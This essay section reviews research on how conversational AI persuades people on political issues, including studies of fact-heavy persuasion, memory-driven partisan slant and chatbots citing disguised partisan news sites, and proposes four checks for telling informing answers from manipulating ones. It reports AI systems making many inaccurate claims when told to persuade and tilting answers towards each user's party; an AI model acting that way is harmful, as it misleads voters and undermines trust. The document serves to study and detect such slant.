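Open persuasion seems to work largely through facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tested, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values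 moved opinion less than that basic instruction did.

Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of this association.

The researchers also assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an AI model whose ratings they had checked against those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Without that instruction, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. These figures suggest roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction and about two without it.

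The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of a model producing claims faster than it can support them.

A dishonest answer about the speed limit could contain as many facts as an honest one. Few readers could check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat, the average length in these experiments. To tell the two answers apart, someone has to check whether the claims are true and whether the AI picked them fairly from the evidence on both sides.

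Newer models are also very persuasive when they argue only one side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. AI may be better at creating doubt than at building confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could strengthen those views.

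Tailoring arguments to the listener added little persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, where giving the model information about the user increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. In a much smaller study, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated with an AI that combined tailored arguments with invented statistics. Participants moved towards the AI's position 51% of the time, compared with 32% after reading a fixed argument by a human. The AI's advantage could have come from the conversation itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a fixed message from one.

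### Slant from memory and sources

An AI can also tailor an answer without the user asking. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on earlier conversations in later ones. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton audit of 160 users' accounts in five states, just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers put each question to a person's own account twice with memory on and twice with it off, which let them see how much answers vary by chance. Two AI judges then rated each answer's partisan slant from −3 to +3 without being told whether it had drawn on memory.

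With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They almost never told people how to vote, and their tone and choice of sources didn't differ much. The slant seems to have come from what they emphasized.

These results are preliminary, the shift is very small, and the researchers measured the answers, not their effect on readers. But users could hardly notice this kind of slant, because they normally see only their own answers. A Democrat and a Republican could each believe they had read the same neutral summary.

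Slant can come from outside the AI company too. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. In 19 answers, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of websites that look like local news outlets but promote Democratic candidates. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

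If the people behind the sites want to mislead voters, they may be manipulating ChatGPT's users even though nobody at OpenAI intends it. The citations could make this worse, because a link to what looks like a local newspaper seems to offer independent support.

Poor sources are one of several common problems in chatbots' answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

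### Four checks on an answer

Four questions can help tell an informing answer from a manipulating one. They don't require knowing what the developer intended, so they apply whether the manipulation is deliberate or accidental.

1. Does the weighting match the evidence?
2. Would each side accept the statement of its own case?
3. Does the treatment stay the same when the sides or the user change?
4. Would the effect survive if readers knew how the AI had built the answer?

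The weighting check applies to the factual part of a question. If most good studies support one conclusion, the answer should make that clear. Experts can disagree about which studies are good, and therefore about the result of the check. The value part has no body of evidence for the answer to match, though the answer can still report public opinion accurately.

To check how an answer presents each side's case, a developer could show each side only the paragraph describing its own view and ask whether they would endorse it. Asking about the whole answer works less well, because many people object to a balanced answer as one-sided. The standard comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". The weighting check is also necessary, because a side might accept a flattering but false version of its case.

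The swap check has two parts. To swap the user, a tester asks the same question from accounts with different histories. Fisher and colleagues call the ideal "uniform neutrality" and write it as:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M(x | K) is the system's answer to question x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information about the user. The answers don't need to match word for word, and the tester should ask each question several times to allow for chance, as the Princeton researchers did. To swap the sides, the tester asks for the case for 20 mph and then the case for 30, and compares the quality of the evidence and the amount of hedging. Swapping company names could similarly show whether a chatbot is less critical of its own maker. A system can treat both sides equally and still reach a conclusion that favours one, since the evidence may be stronger for that side.

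The disclosure check follows from the idea of hidden influence, since an answer that works only because readers don't know how the AI put it together probably misleads them. Telling them that an AI wrote it isn't enough. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed the labels. Thinking that a message comes from an AI may even make people more open to it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. A useful disclosure would list the arguments the AI left out, the sources it relied on and what it knew about the reader.

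This is the least reliable of the four checks, because people can discount a well-supported answer and can be swayed by one they know is trying to persuade them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about partisan bias made a chatbot less persuasive even though it was defending the economists' consensus. In the basic-income experiment, the openly persuasive chatbot changed people's minds although they could tell it was trying to.

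*DeliberationBench* judges answers by their results, comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. But a misleading answer can move opinion in the same direction as a fair one, so someone still has to examine the answer itself.

### Two answers about the speed limit

In a fictional example, 15 good studies have looked at towns that cut their speed limit from 30 to 20 mph. Twelve found that serious injuries fell, by an average of 15%, and three found no change. A resident asks a chatbot whether their town should do the same, and the chatbot could give either of two answers.

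Answer A: "Supporters say a lower limit would make the streets feel calmer and more pleasant. Many parents like the idea. Opponents cite a study that found no fall in serious injuries, and they expect most journeys to take longer. Experts disagree, so it's up to you."

Answer B: "Of 15 studies of similar towns, 12 found fewer serious injuries after the limit fell to 20, by about 15% on average. Three found no change. A trip across town would take up to two minutes longer. The studies can't settle whether fewer injuries are worth the delay. Supporters think they are. Opponents think that two minutes a trip for thousands of people is too much, and that safer crossings would be a better use of the money."

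Answer A fails the weighting check because it mentions one of the three studies that found no change and none of the 12 that found fewer injuries. It still looks more balanced than Answer B, since it gives each side exactly 19 words, and every sentence in it could be true. "Experts disagree" is accurate only in the sense that they aren't unanimous. Answer B reports the full count and treats whether the delay is worth it as a separate question.

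Supporters would reject answer A's statement of their case because it leaves out their main reason, fewer injuries. Opponents might be happy with how it states theirs. Answer B gives each side a reason that side would probably recognize, but the developer should check with both sides, because some drivers may have a better objection that the AI missed.

The user half of the swap check needs more than one answer, so the tester could ask the question ten times as a parent and ten times as a driver. If drivers usually got answer A and parents usually got the 12 favourable studies, the chatbot would be telling each group what it wanted to hear. If both groups got answer B in slightly different words, the chatbot would pass this half. Answer A already does badly on the other half because it offers a study for one side and only pleasant feelings for the other.

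Researchers could run the disclosure check by randomly assigning residents to read answer A, answer A with a note that the AI had left out 12 studies, or an unrelated text. If answer A lowered support for the limit by 4 points without the note and by 1 point with it, three-quarters of its effect depended on readers not knowing about the omission. The note for answer B could disclose only that the AI had counted all 15 studies, which gives readers no reason to change their minds back.

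Residents can try a rough version of these checks themselves by turning memory off, asking the question again from the opposite point of view, and asking what evidence the answer left out. The chatbot may repeat its mistakes, so on an important question they should also open some of the sources.

### What each format is likely to do

The table compares six formats. Support is direct if researchers have tested AI answers in that format, and inferred if the evidence comes from messages written by people or from a related format. A writer can be honest or dishonest in any format, so the four checks apply to every row.

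| Format | Likely effect on belief | Likely effect on polarization | Likely effect on trust | Main risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Moves readers towards its conclusion, often by several points out of 100 | Little change in the gap if both sides read the same message | Lower when the AI argues against the reader | Readers never learn the objections | Direct for belief and trust, mostly inferred for polarization |
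| Balanced | Small average shifts, perhaps towards the better-argued side | No clear change | Both sides approve of it almost as much as an answer that agrees with them | False balance on facts, or a slant that looks neutral | Direct for approval, limited direct evidence for belief and polarization |
| Refutational | Slightly more persuasive than one-sided, and good at correcting misconceptions | Probably little change | Probably higher than for one-sided | Rebutting a weak objection can make readers dismiss a strong one | Mostly inferred |
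| Weighted | Brings factual beliefs closer to the evidence, with less effect on values | Probably little change, since both sides can move the same way | Higher among sceptics, perhaps slightly lower among enthusiasts | Presenting a value judgement as a finding | Inferred |
| Several personas | Stronger than a single voice when the personas agree, unknown when they disagree | Unknown | Unknown | Readers count one model's opinion several times | Direct only for personas that agree, from one small experiment |
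| Tailored to the user | Slightly more persuasive than the same case without tailoring | Could widen the gap if each side gets its own slant | Unknown, though people tend to like answers that agree with them | Users can't see that others get a different answer | Direct for persuasion, inferred for polarization |
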